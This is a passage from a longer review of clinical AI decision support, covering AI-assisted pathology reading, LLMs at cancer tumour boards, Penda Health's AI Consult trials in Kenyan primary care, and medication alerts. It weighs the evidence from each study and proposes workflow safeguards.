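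*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step* points out that a laboratory can check a search for tumour by staining every slide that looks clear, but has no such reference standard in routine use for grades or cell percentages. Finding tumour, grading it and estimating cell percentages therefore need different safeguards.

For search, a concurrent reader is a good default because each mark is quick to check. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose showing the marks in galleries of small images, with one gallery for each colour. The pathologist could review 60 yellow marks without searching for them across nine slides. She should look over the whole slide at low magnification before the marks appear, because the galleries show only what the AI found.

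The extra stain protects patients when both the pathologist and the AI miss a metastasis. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues would drop the stain for apparently clear nodes in patients who had no treatment before surgery, because the AI missed almost no micrometastases. But pathologists who used the AI missed two of ten, and without the stain nobody would have found them. A laboratory that drops the stain should still use it on a random sample of those nodes and decide beforehand how many misses would make it resume staining all of them.

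For **counting**, the pathologist could count the cells in one small area before seeing the AI's count for it. Showing her a percentage and coloured dots is not enough, since the experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study had both. If she finds 18 tumour cells among 60 and the AI finds 33, she has good reason to distrust its figure for the whole slide. If the counts agree in two or three areas, she can use the AI's total instead of averaging it with her own impression. When the total is close to the cut-off for a genetic test, the report should say so, and a colleague should repeat the check. Nobody has tested this method, but it takes only a few minutes and gives her evidence of the AI's accuracy on that slide.

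For grading, the AI should be a second reader. The pathologist has to grade the tumour anyway, so recording her grade before seeing the AI's takes little extra time. The software should then refer the case to a colleague only if the two grades would lead to different treatment, which would avoid many of the reviews that overwhelmed the third English hospital. The colleague should see neither grade, because someone who sees a 2 and a 4 might choose 3 as a compromise instead of judging the image. The laboratory should also send colleagues a few cases in which the pathologist and the AI agree, as this is the only way to find the mistakes they share.

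## Oncology: several defensible options and slow feedback

The pathologist's report is only part of the evidence for a decision about cancer treatment. Suppose surgeons have removed a tumour from the colon of a 68-year-old seamstress, and the pathologist finds no cancer in her lymph nodes. Over the next two weeks, her doctors do a scan that shows no spread, test the tumour's genes, assess her heart and ask what she wants from treatment. A tumour board then considers whether to offer her chemotherapy to lower the risk that the cancer returns, or surveillance, meaning regular examinations with no further treatment unless they find something.

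Surgery alone and surgery plus chemotherapy may both be reasonable choices for the same patient. In an invented example, 80 of 100 similar patients are free of cancer after five years with surgery alone, and 84 of 100 with surgery plus chemotherapy. Some patients would accept months of treatment for that difference, but others would not, especially if numb fingers, a side effect of some chemotherapy, would end their working life. A patient's own outcome will not show whether she chose well, because even if she has chemotherapy and the cancer does not return, surgery alone would probably have cured her.

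### Missing facts and changing guidelines

An LLM that works from a written case summary can use only what the summary contains. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT the relevant guidelines and summaries of 30 patients at a German hospital who had had surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach or bowel, and asked it to recommend what to do next. Twenty-one of the summaries reported no other illnesses, but the patients' average age was 68, so some of the 21 probably had an illness that nobody had recorded. Such an illness can make chemotherapy unsuitable for a patient even when it is appropriate for the tumour.

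Germany's guidelines for bowel and stomach cancer both had major revisions in the year the study covered, so two patients with the same tumour could have needed different advice a few months apart. Krollmann and colleagues judged each recommendation by the version in force on the day the board met, which a doctor cannot do if the recommendation is undated.

Giving the model the current guideline probably helps. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026), a general LLM with access to guidelines agreed with the board more often than a medical LLM without them. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the guidelines.

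ChatGPT's advice varied even when it was given the same summary and the same guidelines. Krollmann and colleagues ran every case three times under each of three sets of guidelines, and all three answers matched in only 61 of the 90 combinations of case and guidelines. They took the majority answer as the recommendation but warn that a two-to-one vote can hide a plausible minority view that a real board would have discussed. A doctor who asks only once can't see whether ChatGPT would have given a different answer on another run.

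An LLM may be more useful for finding gaps in the record than for choosing the treatment. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026), a board made its usual decisions for 17 patients and then saw recommendations from two LLMs. Each LLM named the board's first-choice treatment in about two out of five cases. The board substantially improved its plan for one patient, after an LLM pointed out that a follow-up examination had not been done. One case in 17 is a weak basis for an estimate (95% confidence interval 0% to 29%), but the board could confirm that gap at once, unlike a claim that one treatment was better.

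### What agreement with a board can show

Studies of AI for tumour boards mostly measure how often the system and the board agree. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies, 26 of them on Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. Watson's agreement with doctors ranged from 23% to 96%.

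Watson is now mainly of historical interest. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), IBM's internal documents largely attributed Watson's bad advice to its training on a small number of invented patients and the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer. IBM disputed this account, and Fortune (2018) noted that no patients were harmed. Advisory Board (2018) reported that Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre that helped train Watson, said the faulty advice came from system testing, not the care of real patients.

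Wu and colleagues found that agreement with Watson tended to be lower in advanced disease, in older patients and where hospitals had limited access to the treatments it recommended. The agreement rate therefore partly reflected how closely a hospital's patients and drug supply matched those Watson's advice assumed. Boards can also disagree with a system without being wrong. In studies of other systems, they explained their disagreements by the patient's age or other illnesses, a place in a clinical trial, or an outdated guideline.

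The board is not a reliable standard either. In the German study, ChatGPT's majority recommendation matched the national guidelines in 21 of 30 cases, and so did the board's. Both matched in 17 cases, only ChatGPT in four, only the board in four, and neither in five. ChatGPT matched least often in bowel cancer (5 of 10 cases), which Krollmann and colleagues attribute to the number of points where the guideline leaves the choice open. Among the individual answers that departed seriously from the guidelines, the most common fault was recommending chemotherapy where the guideline treated it as optional, as it is for the seamstress.

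High agreement can also be easy to reach when a board chooses the same type of treatment for most patients. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) reports that several LLMs agreed with a board on about 60% to 70% of patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board's type of treatment in 72% of cases.

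A more basic problem is that the rate of agreement doesn't show whether the board or the system was right when they disagreed. The system's advice can improve the board's decisions only when they disagree and the system is right.

### Adjusting a radiation dose during treatment

Precision oncology fits treatment to the individual patient's tumour and sometimes to its response. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, tested an AI that does this for radiotherapy. Partway through treatment, it combines scans, blood markers and other data to recommend a daily dose for the remaining sessions. It also plots the estimated chances of controlling the tumour and of harming healthy tissue over a range of doses, both of which rise with the dose.

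The participants were physicians and residents from two US institutions. Nine of them assessed eight past patients with lung cancer, and eight assessed nine past patients with liver cancer, which gave 72 decisions for each disease. They chose a dose based on the scans and the treatment plan, then saw the AI's output and chose again.

They changed 41 of the lung decisions (57%) and 34 of the liver decisions (47%), usually towards the AI's recommendation. Two of the nine lung participants never changed a dose. One of them said that several major trials had found no benefit from higher doses in lung cancer. The same doctor later cut a liver patient's dose from 7 to 4 gray per session after seeing the AI recommend 4.2. Prior knowledge of each disease seems to explain this difference better than a general attitude towards AI does.

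The doctors also agreed more with one another after seeing the AI's output, although agreement stayed low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. But people who see the same suggested dose tend to move closer together whether or not it is a good one. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, and the researchers did not test whether doctors would follow deliberately wrong advice.

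By the AI's estimates, the changed decisions barely improved expected outcomes. Niraula and colleagues combined the chances of tumour control and of harm into a score from 0 to 1, and the changes raised it by an average of 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer. Even these estimates may overstate the benefit, because the patients came from the AI's training data.

The plot may have been more useful than the recommendation. Some doctors set aside the recommended dose and used the curves to find another that would spare more healthy tissue, which they could not have done if they had seen only the recommended dose.

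### Thirty-seven doctors without a tumour board

Many hospitals have no tumour board, and a surgeon or family doctor there may have to plan cancer treatment alone. In *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026) gave an LLM system to 37 such doctors: 15 surgeons, 11 gynaecologists and 11 family doctors from general and rural hospitals. The system draws up a plan from the patient's data and the US guidelines. The LLM then scores the plan against the guidelines, and the system withholds plans that score below 80%.

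| Time to decide on a treatment plan | Before the AI (37 doctors) | With AI, at the start (37) | At 3 months (35) | At 6 months (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 0% | 16% | 40% | 68% |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 78% | 76% | 60% | 32% |
| Over 60 minutes | 22% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The doctors got faster, but they all had the AI, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of six months of practice at planning cancer treatment. The doctors also appear to have reported their own times. At six months, 97% rated the AI good or very good for treatment planning, but only 65% wanted to keep using it. The share who agreed that it saved time dropped from 63% to 59% between three and six months, while the times in the table kept falling.

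None of this shows that the plans were right. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not report how often the AI agreed with a tumour board or how these doctors' patients fared. The 80% threshold cannot replace those results, because it applies to a score the LLM gives its own work.

The same study compared patients at four cancer hospitals who had plans from a board alone with others who had plans from a board and the AI together. Within six months, doctors had changed the treatment plan for 25% of the first group and 15.5% of the second. The paper describes no random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also included only newly diagnosed patients aged 60 or under with no other serious illnesses, for whom guidelines work best.

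The board reconsidered every case in which it disagreed with the AI. This second look could have improved plans even if the AI was often wrong, as happened when AI grades prompted reviews of prostate biopsies. Plans can also change without anyone having made a mistake. For example, a doctor may rightly switch drugs because a scan shows the tumour growing. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan did not examine why plans changed.

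### When recoveries seem to confirm a false label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians can learn from outcomes to distrust a faulty system, under conditions that made this much easier than it is in oncology. In the experiment, 241 people recruited online who said they were physicians treated an invented rare disease with a new drug. The results cover the 223 who answered the control questions correctly. An AI had supposedly labelled each of 60 patients as highly or barely sensitive to the drug. The participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

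| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug, and without it | 70%, 20% | 70%, 70% |
| Share given the drug: "high", then "low" sensitivity | 89%, 56% | 78%, 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug, out of 100: "high", then "low" | 70, 51 | 68, 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" patients would have recovered, only because more of the "high" patients got the drug. A physician who compared the two groups without allowing for treatment would have wrongly concluded that the AI's label was right. The average physician also left about 13 of the 30 "low" patients untreated. Six or seven more of them would have recovered with the drug.

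The physicians' mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where the drug had no effect. They left an average of 19 "low" patients untreated, about 13 of whom would have recovered anyway. This gave them a good comparison, but they still rated the drug as moderately effective.

Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been sensible. A physician who knows nothing about a disease has reason to follow a classification that she assumes someone has tested. That can explain who received the drug, but it explains the physicians' ratings less well, because the recoveries were direct evidence about what they were rating. No group saw the same labels from a human expert, so the experiments do not show that labels mislead more when they come from an AI.

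They also cannot show how often oncologists would make this mistake. An oncologist knows the disease, has far more information about each patient and relies on trials to judge whether a drug works. But she never sees 60 nearly identical patients whose results arrive within seconds. Oncology has many tests that sort patients into likely and unlikely responders. If one of them is wrong, a hospital should not count on its doctors to notice from experience, because patients whom the test rules out seldom get the drug and doctors therefore see little of the evidence that could expose the error.

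### What a board can learn from its own patients

Following up outcomes is good practice, but a single board sees too few patients to detect small differences between treatments reliably. In the seamstress's case, detecting the difference between 80% and 84% would take about 1,450 patients on each treatment (with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference). A board that sees 50 such patients a year would need nearly 60 years. Even then the comparison would be unfair, because fitter patients are more likely to get chemotherapy. Evidence of benefit has to come from trials or, failing that, from the pooled records of many hospitals.

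The board can learn other things sooner. Three months after the meeting, it can find out whether the patient received the planned treatment, whether a missing result arrived and changed the plan, and whether side effects forced her to stop treatment. After some years, it can check the AI's forecasts as a group, even if no one knows which treatment was better. If the system predicted that 84% of 200 patients would stay free of cancer and only 70% did, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the board should stop showing the forecast until someone has found the cause.

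### A page of options and a record of dissent

The system should start several days before the meeting by sending the board's coordinator a list of what is missing from the record, such as a test result or a note on the patient's heart, while there is still time to obtain it. The case page should show anything still missing on the day as "unknown", since a blank space is easy to read as "normal".

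For the seamstress, the page might look like this. All its contents are invented.

| | Surveillance | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Free of cancer after five years | 80 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Evidence | Trial published in 2019; few patients over 65 | Same trial |
| Guideline, revised four months ago | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Main drawback for her | Slightly higher risk of relapse | Possible lasting numbness in her fingers |
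| Still unknown | Result of the tumour's DNA repair test | The same result; heart function |
| Her view | Wants to keep sewing | Would consider it for a larger benefit |

The page does not rank the options, because the choice depends on how she weighs relapse against numbness. When the evidence clearly favours one treatment, the page should show this and leave out any option that would be unsafe for the patient. If repeated runs of the LLM give different answers, the page should show how often each answer came up, not just the most common one. It could also list open trials. Wu and colleagues describe MATE, a system for breast cancer boards that identified 61% more patients eligible for trials than the board did alone. Staff can check eligibility against written criteria.

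If the system does make a recommendation, the board should see it only after agreeing on a provisional plan, as the head and neck board did. The minutes should then record which option came second, who preferred it and why, and what finding would change the plan. If the board departs from the guideline or the AI, the minutes need only a short reason, such as "joining a trial" or "too frail", so that reviewers can later tell sound departures from those based on a missing fact. Without such a record, everyone is likely to remember the plan as unanimous once the outcome is known.

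All this gives every member of the board more to read. If eight specialists each spend two extra minutes on each of 30 patients, the meeting takes eight more hours of staff time. If they read the full page only for the ten patients with a real choice to make, it takes two hours and 40 minutes more. The coordinator can check the other 20 against a one-line summary, provided any member can ask for a full discussion.

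An extra minute of preparation by one person takes much less staff time than an extra minute of a meeting. In Ivashchuk and Hovornyan's study, adding the AI lengthened preparation from 21.3 to 26.9 minutes per patient and shortened the decision from 15.6 to 4.9. (The paper gives a combined time of 29.2 minutes with AI, but its parts add up to 31.8, so the saving is about 5 minutes rather than 8.) If one person prepares the case and eight attend the meeting, six more minutes of preparation would save about 86 minutes of specialists' time.

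Saving that time is only useful if the discussion it cut was unnecessary. Five minutes may be enough for a patient with one sensible option, but for the seamstress it could mean that the board accepted the first plan on the screen. A hospital that adopts such a system should spend some of the time it saves on patients who have more than one reasonable option.

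## Primary care: early symptoms, low prevalence and short visits

Months before the tumour board met, the seamstress might have told her family doctor that she was tired. Tiredness can come from poor sleep, low mood, anaemia or an underactive thyroid, and most people who mention it have nothing dangerous. Unlike an oncologist, the family doctor has no referral letter to narrow down the possible causes. She has perhaps 15 minutes and no test results, so she has to get most of her evidence from the conversation.

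Suppose a doctor asks a patient about sleep and work but not about bowel habits, which have changed, and writes "tired for six weeks, sleeping badly, busy at work". An AI that reads only this note might sensibly suggest a thyroid test, but it can't account for the bowel change. It would help most by pointing out, while the patient is still in the room, that the note doesn't mention bowels, bleeding or weight.

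Unlike a trauma team, the doctor can also wait. If the patient comes back in two weeks and is no better, that is new evidence, and it costs far less than a colonoscopy for every tired patient. But waiting works as a test only if the patient comes back, or someone notices when she doesn't. An AI that recommended action at every visit would lose the information that waiting provides. Because serious illness is rare in primary care, most of its warnings would also be false, even if it were accurate.

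### How AI Consult works

The most detailed evidence on an LLM in such visits comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a program in Penda's electronic record that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.

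The clinical officer types her notes as usual. Each time she fills in the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and clicks elsewhere, the record system sends the model everything she has entered for the visit so far. The model also receives a description of Penda's clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of problems at each level of severity. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

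| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinical officer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, but she can open the message |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before she continues |

After a red alert she can change her decision or leave it as it is. If she changes it, the check runs again.

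Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. Its staff first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning appeared.

Missing patient history was the hardest problem. Penda set missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, to trigger a red alert. Gaps in the history also triggered red alerts at first, but there were so many that acting on them all would have changed how the clinics worked too drastically, so Penda relaxed the threshold. This made the program bearable, but clinicians then got fewer firm prompts to fill in history that the AI also needed.

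### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the program ran in the background without showing its output. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about AI Consult, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often the panel found errors when clinicians had the program.

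| Part of the visit | First month | Next seven weeks | Visits for each error avoided, next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% | 14 |

The last two columns imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it.

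In the first month, clinicians had training but little further encouragement. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, although only the AI Consult group could see the alerts. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic as a coach, told clinicians how they compared with their peers and praised those who dealt with their alerts. The share of visits ending with an unresolved alert fell to 20% in the AI Consult group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Korom and colleagues credit these measures for much of the improvement. However, Penda also improved the prompts during the first month and fixed delays that had made some advice arrive too late, so the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of a better product.

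The raters, like the AI, had access only to the notes. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without. A longer note may reflect a better conversation, or just a fuller record of the same one. If a clinician asked about a stiff neck but didn't write down the answer, the raters could wrongly count the question as omitted. And because Penda praised clinicians for resolving red alerts, some may have learned to write whatever made the alert go away. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes in place of physicians, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22% rather than 13%, which is consistent with this concern. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have adapted their notes to a language model's criteria.

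The raters also recorded a fall in unsuitable prescriptions, which better wording explains less convincingly. But the ratings were noisy. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit, and fewer than 40% responded. Among those who responded, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received unsuitable drugs were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they felt that someone had taken their illness seriously.

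Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and Penda's reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. AI Consult could not have helped in three of the cases because the necessary detail was never in the record or the patient left too early. In another, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died even though AI Consult had produced several red alerts. The death occurred in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

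OpenAI makes the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and helped with the analysis and writing. Seven authors worked for OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. The random assignment and blinded ratings reduce the risk of bias, but researchers with less at stake still need to confirm the result.

### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

Four days after that study ended, a trial of an almost identical program began at all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the program and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the authors hold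 stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

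So the adjustment reversed the direction of the result. Adjusting made sense because one clinic contributed 90 patients to the AI group and 585 to the other group, and clinics may differ in how ill their patients are. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment, and is still not significant, is weak evidence. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is the decrease in the adjusted odds of failure, not in the number of patients whose treatment failed.

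The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest reduction, so it does not rule out a modest benefit from AI Consult. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 2,000 of the records and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinical officer had AI Consult (odds ratio about 1.7 for each). Yet the trial found no improvement in the decisions it tracked, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these patient groups were small, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that notes improved more than care did.

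The clinical officers also did not use much of the advice. The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their response was justified in only 28%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the program, which may be why so many good alerts had little effect.

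The trial's timing could also have hidden a benefit of AI Consult. In the first study, the share of visits whose first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among the others, so users may have learned to avoid common mistakes. If some of them then joined the trial's control group, what they had learned would have narrowed the difference between the two groups.

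### What clinicians do not think to ask

An earlier version of AI Consult worked only when a clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) analysed its use in 258,106 visits in 2024 and collected the views of 42 staff. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months as colleagues and trainers encouraged it. Clinicians chose the short summary for 61% of their requests and the comprehensive version for 15%. They often didn't use the tool when they felt confident about a case.

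Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described to NPR a case in which such a button would not have helped. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold and had no doubts that would have led her to press a button. The later version of AI Consult showed a yellow message telling her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The AI could help because someone had entered the heart rate, and its message led her to look for evidence that the note lacked. But fever alone often raises an infant's heart rate, so most examinations prompted this way will find nothing abnormal. Njeri finds the program's advice helpful about half the time.

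In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations from the button version in 7.8% of them, although 99% of the management advice agreed with local guidelines. Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found none. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of that size would find no harmful recommendations only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. In 62% of the visits, clinicians left their notes unchanged after seeing the advice, which would have limited both the harm and the benefit.

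### Explanations on demand

Short visits leave clinicians little time to study an AI's reasons. Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021), in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, explored what clinicians would use instead. They designed a tool to help primary care clinicians choose antidepressants. Guidelines offer many options but little help in choosing among them. Ten clinicians discussed early sketches of the tool. Eight clinicians, four of them from the first group, then tried a revised prototype on an invented patient.

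The tool's first version explained its predictions by listing influential features from the patient's record. The clinicians found the list unnecessary and ill suited to a short appointment. They wanted to decide once whether to trust the tool, based on trials and their colleagues' experience, rather than decide again for every patient. But they wanted reasons when the output surprised them. One was surprised that the tool favoured nortriptyline, an older antidepressant she rarely considered. Others could not see why an apparently ordinary patient had a high predicted risk of stopping treatment. Without an explanation, clinicians often abandoned the recommendation.

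Jacobs and colleagues therefore propose explanations that clinicians open on demand and that show how and why the advice departs from standard care. An explanation for nortriptyline might state that guidelines prefer other drugs first but that this patient also has migraines. This limits the clinician's reading to information that could change her mind.

Offering explanations on demand is a sensible use of scarce time, but the proposal comes from interviews with 14 clinicians at one academic medical centre, and the study did not test whether it improves decisions. It also helps doctors catch only errors that surprise them. If the AI gives the seamstress's doctor the conventional advice to test the thyroid, the doctor will have no reason to open the explanation and will still not have asked about the patient's bowels. The tool therefore also needs a check for missing information that appears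 whether or not the doctor is surprised.

The clinicians also wanted to enter information missing from the record, such as a patient's fear of a particular side effect, and see how the options changed. They wanted predictions to come with a next step. For a patient likely to stop treatment, several could name one, such as arranging a phone call in two weeks. They were more wary of a score that marked patients as stable, because it might lead doctors to space out visits while a patient suffered side effects at home.

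### From clinical officers to family physicians

AI Consult would probably help family physicians less than it helped the clinical officers at Penda. Family physicians train for much longer and probably make fewer of the errors that it caught there. Like the most experienced doctors in the eardrum experiment, they probably also make more correct decisions that wrong advice could overturn.

Patients in the Kenyan trial also differed from those of a family physician in Europe, who may spend much of the day with older people who have several illnesses and take many drugs. Only 1.5% of the trial's patients were over 55, and 60% had a fever or an infection. In older patients, the guideline for one illness may be wrong for someone with three others. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found that an LLM working on real British records failed mainly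 because it applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient and misunderstood how care works in practice, and less often because it lacked knowledge of drugs. The same patterns appeared with a range of leading models, so replacing GPT-4o with a newer one may not prevent these failures.

Penda was also unusually well prepared. It had used electronic records since 2017 and had staff to audit care, coach clinicians and adapt the software to Kenyan guidelines. A practice that switches on a similar program without this preparation might see results closer to those of Penda's first month. But Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards than Penda's might benefit more, because they have more to improve.

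The lessons about timing should generalize better than the error rates, because doctors everywhere find it awkward to reverse a plan they have just explained and are unlikely to ask for help when they feel confident.

### A quiet check that can also advise waiting

Software for primary care should check every visit in the background and interrupt very rarely. Even at the end of the first Penda study, the first check produced a red alert in 35% of visits. At that rate, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would get pop-ups in about ten visits, too many to treat each one as an emergency.

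| Situation | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| It finds no problem | Show that the check has finished, without implying that the care is right |
| An important question has no answer in the note | Show one short question before the doctor enters a diagnosis |
| A dangerous finding has no matching action, such as low oxygen in an infant who is about to go home | Interrupt |
| The doctor plans to wait | Ask for a return date and warning signs, and tell the practice if the patient doesn't return |

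The wording of the first row matters because a green tick can make clinicians too confident. At Penda, raters found errors in 21% of the diagnoses and 34% of the treatment plans that the program finally marked green.

For the seamstress, the prompt might read "Any change in bowels, bleeding or weight?" Like a triage suggestion, it should not name a diagnosis. The doctor should also be able to answer "not asked", because a hurried doctor who can clear the prompt only by entering a finding may type "no change" without asking. Later readers and the AI will then treat that answer as fact.

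An AI that reads visit notes can respond to missing information by recommending another test or a referral. The evidence from Penda gives little reason to trust such recommendations. Raters found more errors in history, diagnosis and treatment in visits that ended in red than in those that ended in green. For tests, the error rates were nearly the same, at 29% after a final red and 31% after a final green. Suggestions about tests should therefore not interrupt the clinician unless a delay would be dangerous.

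AI Consult did not obviously lead to more treatment or testing in the trial. Patients at risk of diabetes were about as likely to have a test in either group. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. But diagnostic tests are limited in Kenyan primary care, and doctors who can order a scan with one click have far more opportunity to overuse testing.

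Suppose a program flags 200 patients a year at one practice for possible bowel cancer, and four have it. If the doctor refers all 200, 196 people will worry and perhaps have a colonoscopy unnecessarily, and everyone on the hospital's list will wait longer. If she first asks the missing questions, orders a simple blood test and sees the patients again in two weeks, she might need to refer only 50, including the four with cancer. Two weeks will probably make little difference to a bowel cancer, but a child with meningitis could die within a day. The software should therefore suggest a return visit only when the suspected illness can safely wait, and base the proposed date on how quickly that illness could get worse.

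## Prescribing: many small decisions and frequent alerts

Doctors in every specialty prescribe drugs, and many orders take less than a minute. Software can check part of each order against written rules, such as a maximum dose or a list of drugs that are dangerous together. At the hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 92,272 orders set off 7,098 interaction alerts, about one for every 13 orders. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes an older system in Israel that produced 37 alerts of all kinds for every 100 prescriptions. At these rates, a doctor who writes 50 orders a day would see about four interaction alerts at the hospital and 18 or 19 alerts of all kinds with the Israeli system.

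### From the choice of drug to the bedside

Suppose the man with the repaired aorta has left intensive care and now has a chest infection. A ward doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin intravenously. The patient already takes simvastatin for his cholesterol, and clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin so much that the two together can destroy muscle. He also takes a drug that suppresses stomach acid. The intensive care staff started it to prevent bleeding, and nobody has stopped it.

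| Step | What has to be right | Possible AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of drug | It suits the illness and the patient | A short list of suitable drugs |
| Dose | Amount, frequency and duration | A calculator that uses weight, kidney function and the reason for treatment |
| Interaction check | No clash with other drugs, allergies or illnesses | Written rules, with a filter for irrelevant alerts |
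| Pharmacist review | The whole drug list makes sense | An LLM that reads the notes, or a model that picks out unusual orders |
| Administration | Right patient, drug and time, and the dose is still safe | A warning to the nurse when a new result makes the next dose unsafe |

Some of this support does not need machine learning. Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, in *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, describe a tool that calculates the dose from a drug formulary after the prescriber enters the reason for treatment.

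### What a 92% override rate can hide

Doctors overrode 92% of the 7,098 interaction alerts. Override rates above 90% are also common for allergy alerts, according to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, but prescribers considered most of those overrides appropriate. They were judging their own decisions, so independent checks are more convincing. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists examined 647 alerts, nearly all rated high severity, and found that 17% had incorrect content. For example, 28 alerts warned of dangerously high potassium from products that contain very little of it.

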